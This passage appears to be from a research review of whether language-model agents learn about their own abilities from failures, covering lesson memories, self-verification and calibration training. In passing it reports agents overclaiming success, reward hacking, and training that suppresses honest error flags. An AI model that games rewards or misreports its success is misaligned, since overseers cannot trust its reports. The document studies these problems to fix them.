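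Experiments suggest that making a model larger does not, by itself, stop its past errors from leading to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model's record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even among models with over 200 billion parameters. Nobody had told the models that the answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model continues its record in the most likely way, and so drifts towards the character of someone who makes mistakes. If so, the model does respond to evidence of its own failures, but by making more errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each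 turn afresh.

Reasoning protected models less when the failed attempt was a full solution to the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed eleven reasoning models a wrong draft and told them to check it before writing their own solution. On hard cases of the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B scored 78 per cent without a draft and 43 per cent with one. The models' new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure, and on most tests labelling the draft as wrong did not restore the lost accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

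In that experiment, wrong drafts had little effect on the strongest models, lowering GPT-5's scores by at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most about four on four small sets of competition problems. But the drafts came from open-weight models, so neither model was seeing its own failures. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses, of around 40 per cent in both mathematics and coding, for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when earlier wrong answers remained in the conversation. Nobody pointed out the errors to those models or asked them to look for any, which may explain the difference.

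Capable agents get stuck even when the feedback is explicit. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash often repeated a failed search with identical arguments. On two question-answering tests, it made at least one repeated call in 30 to 45 per cent of tasks when it chose its calls one at a time, and in 2 to 6 per cent when it planned them all in advance. *SciAgentGym* (2026), which covers scientific software, reports that stronger models escape such loops more often than weaker ones.

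In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters the same errors in different parts of the conversation. Whether a model retried, corrected the call or gave up also depended on where the error appeared. Putting it in a new user message, with the failed exchange still visible, raised success on one test by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those of 32 to 70 billion. The error provides the same evidence about the model's abilities wherever it appears, so a model that had drawn a settled conclusion about them should not react so differently.

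### When agents check their own work

An agent working alone often has to produce its own feedback by writing tests and inspecting the results, so what it learns about itself depends on how good those checks are. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each. They used language models to find when an agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was right.

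| | Average of ten | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution correct | 32% | 12% | 49% | 49% |
| Wrong solutions the agent's check caught | 61% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Solution really wrong when the check found an error | 93% | 99% | 87% | 85% |
| Solution really correct when the check was clean | 52% | 30% | 64% | 67% |
| Caught errors the agent repaired | 49% | 24% | 75% | 71% |
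| Final solution correct | 57% | 27% | 79% | 78% |

The agents checked their work almost every time. When a check reported an error, there nearly always was one. But only about half of the solutions that passed a check were correct, even though correct solutions passed 90 per cent of their checks. This is because most first solutions were wrong. Out of every 100, on average, 32 were correct and about 29 of those passed. Of the 68 wrong ones, about 26 also passed, so about 29 of the 55 that passed were correct.

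An agent that counted its clean checks would therefore estimate its first-attempt success rate at about 55 per cent instead of 32. It would also have no record of the errors it missed, which are the ones it most needs to know about.

The table also shows that a model can repair most of the errors it catches and still miss half of its mistakes. GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors it caught, compared with a quarter for the small Qwen model, and these repairs account for much of its final score. But it caught a smaller share of its errors than Qwen did. This doesn't necessarily mean it checks less carefully, since a strong model's errors are probably harder to spot.

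### Forecasts by models released in 2026

The same two frontier models are poor judges of their finished work. In *AgentTime* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs and then estimated the programs' scores on hidden tests. Both models overestimated the scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little relation to which programs did well. One reason may be that weak checks had found no problems in the programs.

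Two later models misjudged their scores in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a mark in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points, and predicted 86 per cent for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Opus 5 is clearly not overconfident as Opus 4.8 was, but this doesn't show that it ranks its programs any better.

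Models do better on some shorter tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for Opus 4.1. But this improvement from one model to the next does not show that either would revise its forecasts after a run of failures.

These tests of 2026 models measure how well a model judges its work, without first showing it a record of its results. The contract experiment showed models their record, but its newest models date from late 2025 and had their reasoning switched off. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating it with longer tasks that a model cannot solve by reasoning alone, so that reasoning could stay on. Until someone does that with current models, the best evidence that a solver can learn which tasks it fails comes from training that changes its weights. In *Can an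 Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on its own results became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

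## Are written lessons from past failures a self-model?

Failures that stay in a solver's context teach it little about which tasks it fails. Many systems add a step in which a model reads the record of an attempt, writes down what went wrong and saves the note for later tasks. A store of these notes is called a lesson memory, and it is plain text that anyone can read. It is the obvious place to look for a self-model, meaning a description of the solver's own abilities and limits that the solver can consult.

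### Reflexion

The best-known early lesson memory is Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, which has three parts. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task. An evaluator, which may be a model or a simple program, scores the attempt, often as pass or fail. A self-reflection model then reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note on what went wrong and what to try next. The actor starts the task again with the notes in its input, and the cycle repeats until an attempt passes or the trials run out. The memory kept only the last one to three notes, to fit the context windows of the time.

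On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks within twelve trials, and its success rate was 22 percentage points higher with the notes than when it retried without them. The evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a reflection if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the gain was about 20 points. Some of that came from having the last attempt in memory. In a version of the test that supplied the relevant articles, written reflection added 8 points over having the last attempt alone.

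With Reflexion, GPT-4 reflected on the results of tests it had written itself, and its score on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, rose from 80.1 to 91.0 per cent. Reflection helped only when combined with the tests. On 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent unaided, 60 per cent with tests alone, 52 per cent with reflection alone and 68 per cent with both. On a second set of Python exercises, its score fell by three points because its tests too often passed wrong programs. Reflexion did not improve the results of a weak open model, or of an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

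One published note comes from an agent that has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. At desk 1 the agent sees both the mug and a lamp, but it picks up the mug and goes to desk 2. There it decides that it has found a lamp, although the list of objects contains none, and tries twice to switch it on. In its note, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and records that the lamp is on desk 1. Its next attempt succeeds.

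The note is a poor diagnosis. The agent had walked away from a lamp in plain view and then imagined another, so the order of its search was not the problem. Although the note is written in the first person, its useful part was a fact about the room: the lamp's location, which was still correct on the second trial because the room was the same.

### How later systems keep their lessons

Reflexion writes notes for retrying a single task. Later systems carry lessons from one task to the next, so they need a way to select which lessons to keep and which to show the solver.

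*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a passage of advice. After every task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and the system simply adds them to the store. For a new task, the system uses embeddings (numerical representations of text) to find the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the solver's instructions.

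This memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on WebArena's web tasks from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent. On the shopping tasks alone, the model scored 39.0 per cent without a memory, 46.5 with lessons from successes and 49.7 with lessons from failures as well, so successes account for about 70 per cent of the gain. The judge correctly labelled 72.7 per cent of the shopping attempts as successes or failures, and results hardly changed with simulated judges whose accuracies ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. A record of what the solver can do should get noticeably worse when three entries in ten confuse successes with failures, so the lessons probably help because of the advice they contain.

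*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its entire memory after each task. When the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, the model cut it to 122 in one step, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it had scored with no memory. The paper's method, ACE, instead keeps the memory as a list of separate bullet points. The solver marks which bullets helped or misled it, a second model extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into small additions. Ordinary code merges these into the list, removes near-duplicates and updates each bullet's counts of help and harm. All three roles used the same language model in the main tests, and the average gain on agent tasks was 10.6 per cent over strong alternatives.

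Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, combine a lesson memory with training, and choose lessons partly by their results. Lesson $i$ gets the score

$$S_i = \alpha r_i + (1-\alpha)\left(u_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the similarity between the new task and the one that produced the lesson, $u_i$ is a running average of the agent's success when it had the lesson in its input, $n_i$ is how often the system has retrieved the lesson, $N$ is the total number of retrievals, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The square root gives little-used lessons a chance. On WebShop, an agent trained without lessons succeeded in 74.7 per cent of tasks. Choosing lessons by similarity alone gave 70.1 per cent, though with wide variation between runs, and the full formula gave 78.6.

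The running average $u_i$ is close to a fact about the solver, since it measures how well this agent does with a given piece of advice. But it also depends on how hard the tasks were, and the agent never sees the average, which is used only to choose which lessons appear.

### Facts, rules and statements about the solver

Only lessons about the solver itself would belong in a self-model. Examples are "I tend to stop searching too early" and "I skip boundary cases", the second of which the solver in the phone-number example might have written. "This API needs a date" is a fact about the environment, as is the location of the lamp, and "Search every drawer before you start on the shelves" is a rule of procedure.

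Procedural rules can be based on unrecorded facts about the solver. Ouyang and colleagues trace how one lesson, about finding a user's information on a website, changes during a run. It begins as an instruction to look for navigation links, and a later version includes advice to recheck identifiers to avoid simple mistakes. The agent had presumably been getting identifiers wrong. But the rule leaves out how often this happened, so the agent could not use it to forecast its own success, and another model might not need the advice at all.

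The prompts used to generate lessons encourage this conversion of habits into rules. *DAEDALUS* (2026) prompts a model to check whether the agent acted before reading all of the task's context or did more work than needed, which are both questions about the agent's habits. The model must then write "discrete, actionable lessons", so a finding that the agent acts too soon will likely become an instruction to read everything first.

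No study appears to have counted how many stored lessons are about the solver. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) comes closest. Its agent can look up the records its lessons came from, and 44 per cent of these look-ups were for a procedure, 28 per cent for a specific fact, 18 per cent for the cause of a failure and 10 per cent for a workaround. The causes may include the agent's own habits, but the paper has no separate category for them. It also counts what the agent looked up, which may differ from what the memory contains.

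A few systems do keep an explicit record of the agent's limits. *ReSight* (2026), which concerns agents that act in physical surroundings, prompts a model to write a "capability ledger". The ledger lists the operations that would have helped with difficult queries and classifies each as one the agent can perform directly, by combining tools, only in part or not at all. A "gap map" then groups the doubtful answers by cause. These are limits of the agent's tools more than of its judgement, and the system uses the list to decide which tools to build.

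### Learning from failures alone

If lessons describe a solver's weaknesses correctly, they should help on any task where those weaknesses matter. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) severely tests this prediction. Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through tasks that its underlying model had already failed all three times it tried. Only failed attempts led to new lessons. Neither the agent nor the model writing the lessons saw a verdict, a score or a correct answer, or was told that the selected attempts had all failed.

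The team compared the frameworks ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. SkillOpt edits a single document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for recurring kinds of task. The team tested ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not every model in every framework. The four environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, a corrected version of WebArena and τ²-Bench-Verified, where the agent serves simulated customers of airlines, shops and a telephone company.

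After each memory update, the agent retried the tasks the update was based on. At intervals, the researchers also froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had never seen. The lessons helped the agent solve some tasks it had previously failed, but rarely helped with new ones. On WebArena, agents with ReasoningBank solved between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of the tasks they had failed, while most finished at or below their starting level on new tasks. Some of the improvement on old tasks may be luck, since an agent that has failed a task four times can still pass it on the fifth try.

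Some declines were steep. On WebArena's discussion forum, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 25.9 to 7.4 per cent, or from seven of 27 tasks to two. On WebShop, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness dropped from 31.1 to 23.8. Some combinations improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 on WebShop. Extending the ALFWorld series to 800 failed tasks brought no sustained improvement.

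An agent that fixes a failure on a particular task can retain the fix. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that worked on its own mistakes and stored the resulting lessons kept 76.9 per cent of its fixes when it met the same task a second time and 67.3 per cent the third time. An agent that only retried kept 52.4 and 42.9 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues had three people compare the lessons of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol, with what had happened, to find out why so little carried over to new tasks. A single update could contain several errors. The ranges below cover different environments and, for Qwen3.5-27B, all three frameworks. GPT-5.6 Sol used only Evo-Harness.

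| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success: crediting a step that contributed to the failure | Praising an exhaustive search that used up the step limit | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Misattribution: missing the real cause or inventing one | Taking filters on the wrong page as proof that it was the right page | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Distortion: dropping conditions or adding certainty | Turning "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 24–35% | 20–26% |
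| Harmful guidance: turning a mistake into an instruction | Handing a customer to a human after three failed explanations | 33–43% | 23–27% |

With Evo-Harness, where the two models are comparable, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate in ten of twelve comparisons. Its lessons were still wrong too often to be trusted as descriptions of the model. The set-up partly explains the high rate of false successes, since a model that has not been told an attempt failed will naturally look for things that went well.

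The rule about handing over customers shows how a memory can leave out a fault in the solver. In a later episode, an agent with this rule told a customer to look for menu items called "check_network_status" and "run_speed_test". These were the names of internal functions, and the customer could not find them. The agent then applied its rule, which treats a customer's confusion as a reason to stop, and passed the case to a human, although several repairs remained untried. An accurate lesson would have been that the agent gives customers internal names as if they were visible on the phone.

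Zhang, Liu and colleagues report lower error rates for RetroAgent. Invented content appeared in 8.8 per cent of lessons from failures, and in 3.8 per cent when the model could compare the failure with a successful attempt. But GPT-4o judged these lessons, whereas Zhao and colleagues used human judges, and invented content is a narrower fault than getting the cause of a failure wrong.

Removing the false lessons did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified as correct and tested five combinations of model, framework and environment. Recovery of old failures improved modestly in all five, but on new tasks four of them did no better than an agent with no memory. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks that produced them.

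The team then changed what Qwen3.5-27B could learn from. Showing the lesson-writing model the verifier's full output, including the score and any missing required actions, helped a little on new tasks. So did letting the agent return to a failed task and investigate for up to 20 more turns. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more, although the comparison is uneven because the successes came from easier tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three. The result still agrees with ReasoningBank's results on shopping tasks, where most of the gain also came from successes. A successful attempt shows a complete procedure that works, and a solver can copy it without knowing anything about its own weaknesses.

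Sometimes a failure comes from the benchmark rather than the solver. In a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested ACE on Toolathlon, a benchmark of hard and varied tool-use tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents without a lesson memory. Hu then built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and in only 35 did the evidence also support a fault in the agent. In the other 39, a lesson about the agent's weakness would have lacked good evidence. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, these figures can't be used to estimate how common the defects are across Toolathlon.

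Hu also gave the lesson-writing model its own memory, so it could learn across tasks how to write better lessons. Neither of the two versions reliably helped on AppWorld, where ACE itself does well. With a smaller model, the list of lessons grew much longer and performance fell.

### A record of past judgements

A memory can also store evidence of reliability without any advice. *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that operate websites, phones and command lines. Before each action, a critic (a second copy of the agent's model) states the probability that the action will advance the task. After the task, the model reads the whole record five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote. The bank stores the task, the situation, the action, what happened, the label and the critic's original probability. For a new action,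 the critic sees the two most similar records of each kind, productive and unproductive.

The critic with the bank had the best or joint best calibration and AUROC among seven training-free methods in all twelve combinations of four benchmarks and three models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, so the critic ranked actions better than chance but made many mistakes.

Removing parts of the system shows what the critic had learnt. The figures are for GPT-5.4 on recorded website tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency.

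| What the critic sees | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No past records | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Records picked at random | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| The most similar records | 0.176 | 0.704 |

Random records produced 70 per cent of the improvement in calibration. They contain little information about the action in question, but they show the critic that actions often fail (only 19.4 per cent of the steps in this test counted as productive). So the critic seems to have learnt mainly how often actions succeed, and only a little about which ones fail. Removing the stored probabilities, the part of the record that concerns the critic's own judgement, raised the average squared gap between forecast and result only slightly, from 0.206 to 0.223.

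The forecasts can guide decisions. When Zeng and colleagues replayed the recorded tasks and set aside the half of the steps with the lowest confidence, the share of correct steps among the rest rose from 19.4 to 28.8 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the best alternative method. But the solver, the part of the system that proposes actions, never sees the bank, which holds the system's record of its own reliability.

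*Closing the Feedback Loop* proposes similar record-keeping for written lessons. Logs track how reliable each rule has been across tasks, and another layer decides which rules to apply and when to abstain.

### What would make a lesson memory a self-model?

To serve as a self-model, a lesson memory would have to contain accurate statements about the solver. Those statements would have to hold on tasks other than the ones that produced them, and the solver would have to use them to make decisions.

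To serve as a self-model, written lessons have to stay accurate. In RetroAgent, an agent's reflections became steadily less accurate as training improved its performance on the tasks, even though it could see how each attempt had turned out. Their accuracy held up when training also rewarded the agent for correctly judging whether its attempts had succeeded. In *Experience Rot* (2026), an agent's own out-of-date experience lowered its success rate by 54 percentage points when something in the environment had changed since its earlier task.

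A general lesson has to draw on many failures, but most systems write a lesson after each one. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined 142 failures in a run of 500 financial calculations. Of these, 115 were textually similar to at least one later failure, and 73 were similar to five or more, even though the agent had added lessons in between. Tasks from a single benchmark tend to produce similar errors, so these counts probably overstate how often the same weakness returned. Still, an agent that analyses each failure separately can find the same weakness many times without recognising it.

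Broader lessons are a risky remedy. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, underspecified lessons did more damage than specific ones on other tasks, including tasks the agent could already solve. A single failure is weak evidence for a claim like "I skip boundary cases", and even ten verdicts leave a success rate very uncertain. A memory system that counted each type of error could delay general statements about the solver until there was enough evidence.

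Solvers readily act on what a memory contains, as the agent that gave up on its customer did, but following an instruction is a limited use of memory. A solver with a self-model could also use its record to decide whether to accept a task, check an answer again or ask for help.

| Memory | What it mostly describes | Accuracy | Use beyond the original task | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | The task at hand | Nothing checks the diagnosis | Built for retries of the same task | The solver |
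| ReasoningBank | Procedures | Often wrong when built from failures alone | Gains when it includes successes, rarely from failures alone | The solver |
| ACE | Strategies, concepts and common failures | Counters show which lessons helped or harmed | Gains on AppWorld, none consistent on Toolathlon | The solver |
| Critic Experience Bank | Past actions and the critic's confidence in them | Well ahead of a critic with no records | Works on new tasks from the same benchmark | The critic |

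None of these memories meets all the conditions. Critic Experience Bank comes closest on accuracy and generality, but its knowledge does not reach the solver. The others do reach the solver, but they mostly describe how to do the task. A natural next experiment would be to give the solver its own record of forecasts and results, sorted by type of error.

Some of what a memory provides may also end up in the weights. After training RetroAgent on WebShop, Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed its lessons. First-attempt success fell from 78.9 to 76.8 per cent in one version and from 82.3 to 77.1 per cent in another, but both stayed above the 66.9 per cent of an agent trained on task rewards alone. The lessons may not explain this advantage, because an agent trained with RetroAgent's extra reward for progress but without lessons reached 79.7 per cent.

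## What does training on a verifier's verdicts teach a model about itself?

Training on verdicts changes a solver's weights, whereas a lesson memory changes what it reads, so training doesn't require putting the lesson into words. The solver could gain three things from this training that are easy to confuse. Its behaviour may come to fit its limits, for instance if it uses a calculator for sums it would otherwise get wrong. It may form an internal estimate of its chance of success, and it may be able to report that estimate when asked. Ordinary training on verdicts rewards only the behaviour. Accurate reports require a different reward, and the internal estimate seems to be at least partly in place before any reward training begins.

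### From eight attempts to one update

Mishra and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a solver writes eight programs for the phone-number task and two of them pass. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. To get each program's advantage, the trainer subtracts this average from the program's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training then makes every token of a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

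For pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages depend only on the share *p* of the group that passed. A short proof in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) starts from the variance,

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Dividing by σ then gives

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With *p* = 0.25, each correct program gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The two successes together have the same weight as the six failures (3.46 in each direction), so a rare success is strongly reinforced.

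| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column comes from a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update for one task equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that would make the right answers more likely and the average direction that would make the wrong ones more likely. When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero, and the original version of GRPO is left with only a term that pulls the solver back towards a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

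The update depends on the solver's success rate, but the solver never receives that rate. The trainer's program computes the rate, *p*, and uses it as a weight. Even the size of the update would not reveal the rate, since two passes out of eight give the same size as six. The update changes the kind of answer the solver tends to write. If the two successful programs checked the first digit of the exchange, the solver becomes more likely to check it.

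The same process can fit a solver's behaviour to its limits. If a solver is bad at long multiplication, its attempts with a calculator will pass more often than those without, and training will make calculator use more common. Training would produce this habit even in a solver with no representation of its success rate, so the habit doesn't show that the solver knows it is bad at multiplication.

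Training on verdicts also has little effect on the tasks a solver most needs to decline. A group of eight attempts has no effect if all eight pass or all eight fail. If the solver's true success rate on a task is θ, the probability of this is θ⁸ + (1 − θ)⁸, which is under 1 per cent when θ is one half, 10 per cent when θ is a quarter and 66 per cent when θ is one in twenty. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would have no effect.

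The method in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and draws more tasks until the batch is full. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a separate estimator that predicts the solver's success rate on each task in advance, so that the solver attempts tasks of medium difficulty. Like Mishra and colleagues' trial records, these estimates belong to the trainer.

Mroueh (2025) shows mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated GRPO updates raise the probability of success above the reference model's, so a model's estimate of its own success rate from early in training would soon be too low.

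### What happens to an honest error flag

An agent often has good evidence about its own answer before the verifier judges it, such as an error message or an implausible result. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether ordinary training teaches an agent to read that evidence. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters turned questions into SQL database queries. The agent saw what its query returned, then flagged its answer as right or wrong. In the main version, it had up to six turns to correct the query. Whether the final answer was right was available to the trainer, but not to the agent during the task.

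Before training, 54.3 per cent of the answers the 7-billion-parameter model flagged as wrong were right. Zhu calls this rate underconfidence. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 68.7 to 75.1 per cent but lowered its underconfidence only to 44.4 per cent.

Zhu's explanation is that the advantage depends only on the outcome but applies to every token, including the flag. When an agent fails and flags the failure, the negative advantage makes that honest flag less likely next time. When it succeeds but doubts its answer, the positive advantage makes the mistaken doubt more likely.

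This is true of each update, but the effects should largely cancel over many samples, at least for a flag that comes after the last query. A false "right" flag on the same failed query would have received the same negative advantage. Ordinary training therefore doesn't push the final flag in a consistent direction, so it is too strong to say that it trains the agent to hide its errors. The results fit this weaker claim. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's underconfidence rose from 18.7 to 36.5 per cent in the version with several turns, and fell slightly, from 25.2 to 23.7 per cent, with one turn. Some of any rise comes from the model getting more answers right, which makes a careless "wrong" flag more likely to land on a right answer.

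Zhu's remedy is to add 0.1 to the reward whenever the flag matches the outcome.

| Answer | Agent's flag | Ordinary reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1.1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |

In a group containing one attempt of each kind, the four advantages are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. A failed attempt that is honestly flagged still gets a negative advantage (−0.90), but it is less negative than the one for a false claim of success (−1.09).

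The bonus has a much larger effect when every attempt fails. Suppose all eight do, and the agent reports the failure in two of them. The rewards are 0.1 twice and 0 six times, with an average of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043. Those two attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if two of the eight had passed, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the small size of the bonus. Tasks that are far too hard for the agent, which have no effect in ordinary training, now train only its judgement. To protect accuracy, Zhu removes the bonus for the last third of training.

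| 7-billion-parameter model, up to six turns | Before training | Ordinary training | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| "Wrong" flags that were mistaken (underconfidence) | 54.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| "Right" flags that were mistaken (overconfidence) | 25.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| All flags that matched the outcome | 73.1% | 76.2% | 77.8% |

The fall in underconfidence is less impressive than it looks, because the model trained with the bonus avoided mistaken "wrong" flags largely by rarely flagging any answer as wrong. An agent that flagged every answer as right would match the outcome as often as its answers were right. The model trained with the bonus beat that baseline by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 after ordinary training and 4.4 before any training. Zhu also reports a combined score that gives a small credit for each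 "wrong" flag, so the number of these flags can be calculated. The model flagged about 12 of every 100 answers as wrong before training, about 7 after ordinary training and fewer than 2 with the bonus. It caught roughly 27, 15 and 6 per cent of its wrong answers, respectively. This may be partly because an agent with several turns fixes the errors it notices, which leaves fewer obvious ones at the end.

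The evidence is better for single-turn agents, which cannot hide a noticed error by repairing it. For these agents, the bonus cut the smaller Qwen model's underconfidence from 23.7 to 1.3 per cent, and the model's flags beat the always-right baseline by 9.5 points instead of 7.2.

Zhu then trained these single-turn agents further, using their own flags as the reward in place of the verifier's verdicts. The agent that had trained with the bonus gained 2.8 points of accuracy. The other gained 0.5; it soon flagged nearly every answer as right, so the rewards in each group were almost identical and training stalled.

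### Paying for accurate confidence

A yes-or-no flag can't express a 30 per cent chance of success. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, along with each answer. The reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting and other fields. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

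If an answer has a probability θ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \theta^2 - (q-\theta)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability θ. If θ is 0.25, an honest solver scores 0.06 on average and one that claims certainty scores −0.5. An honest solver's average score is θ², which grows with θ, so it scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

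Some honest scoring rules lack this second property. Under a logarithmic penalty, which is common in machine learning, an honest solver with a 25 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while one that deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for suitably bounded penalties, but the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

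They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and also tested it on six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
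| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The figures for ordinary training are what one would expect from a model that always claims to be 100 per cent sure. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.5 and a calibration error equal to its error rate. The trained model's error rate was 37 per cent on HotpotQA and 46 per cent elsewhere. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because it got more answers right, and its stated confidence contained almost no information about which answers those were.

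Yet some of that information was available inside the model. The average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, better than the stated confidence of the model trained to be calibrated. A model can therefore have a usable signal of its own success without expressing it. On mathematics, however, the same measure was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.52.

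The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason in the same way reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

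The improvement only partly carried over to other sets of questions, where the average error was still large, at 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes expressed high confidence in several answers that contradicted each other. *UCPO* describes existing rewards for uncertainty that led to overconfidence or to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the trainer wanted.

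It is also unclear how much of the calibrated confidence is about the solver itself. A third of the altered HotpotQA questions had lost both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model could improve its forecasts by noticing the missing paragraphs, which would make the questions hard for any model. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, a model gives a patient with fever and a bloody cough a 40 per cent chance of tuberculosis and 30 per cent each for pneumonia and bronchitis. Those numbers may reflect the lack of a chest X-ray more than any weakness in the model.

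### Training a solver to hand over

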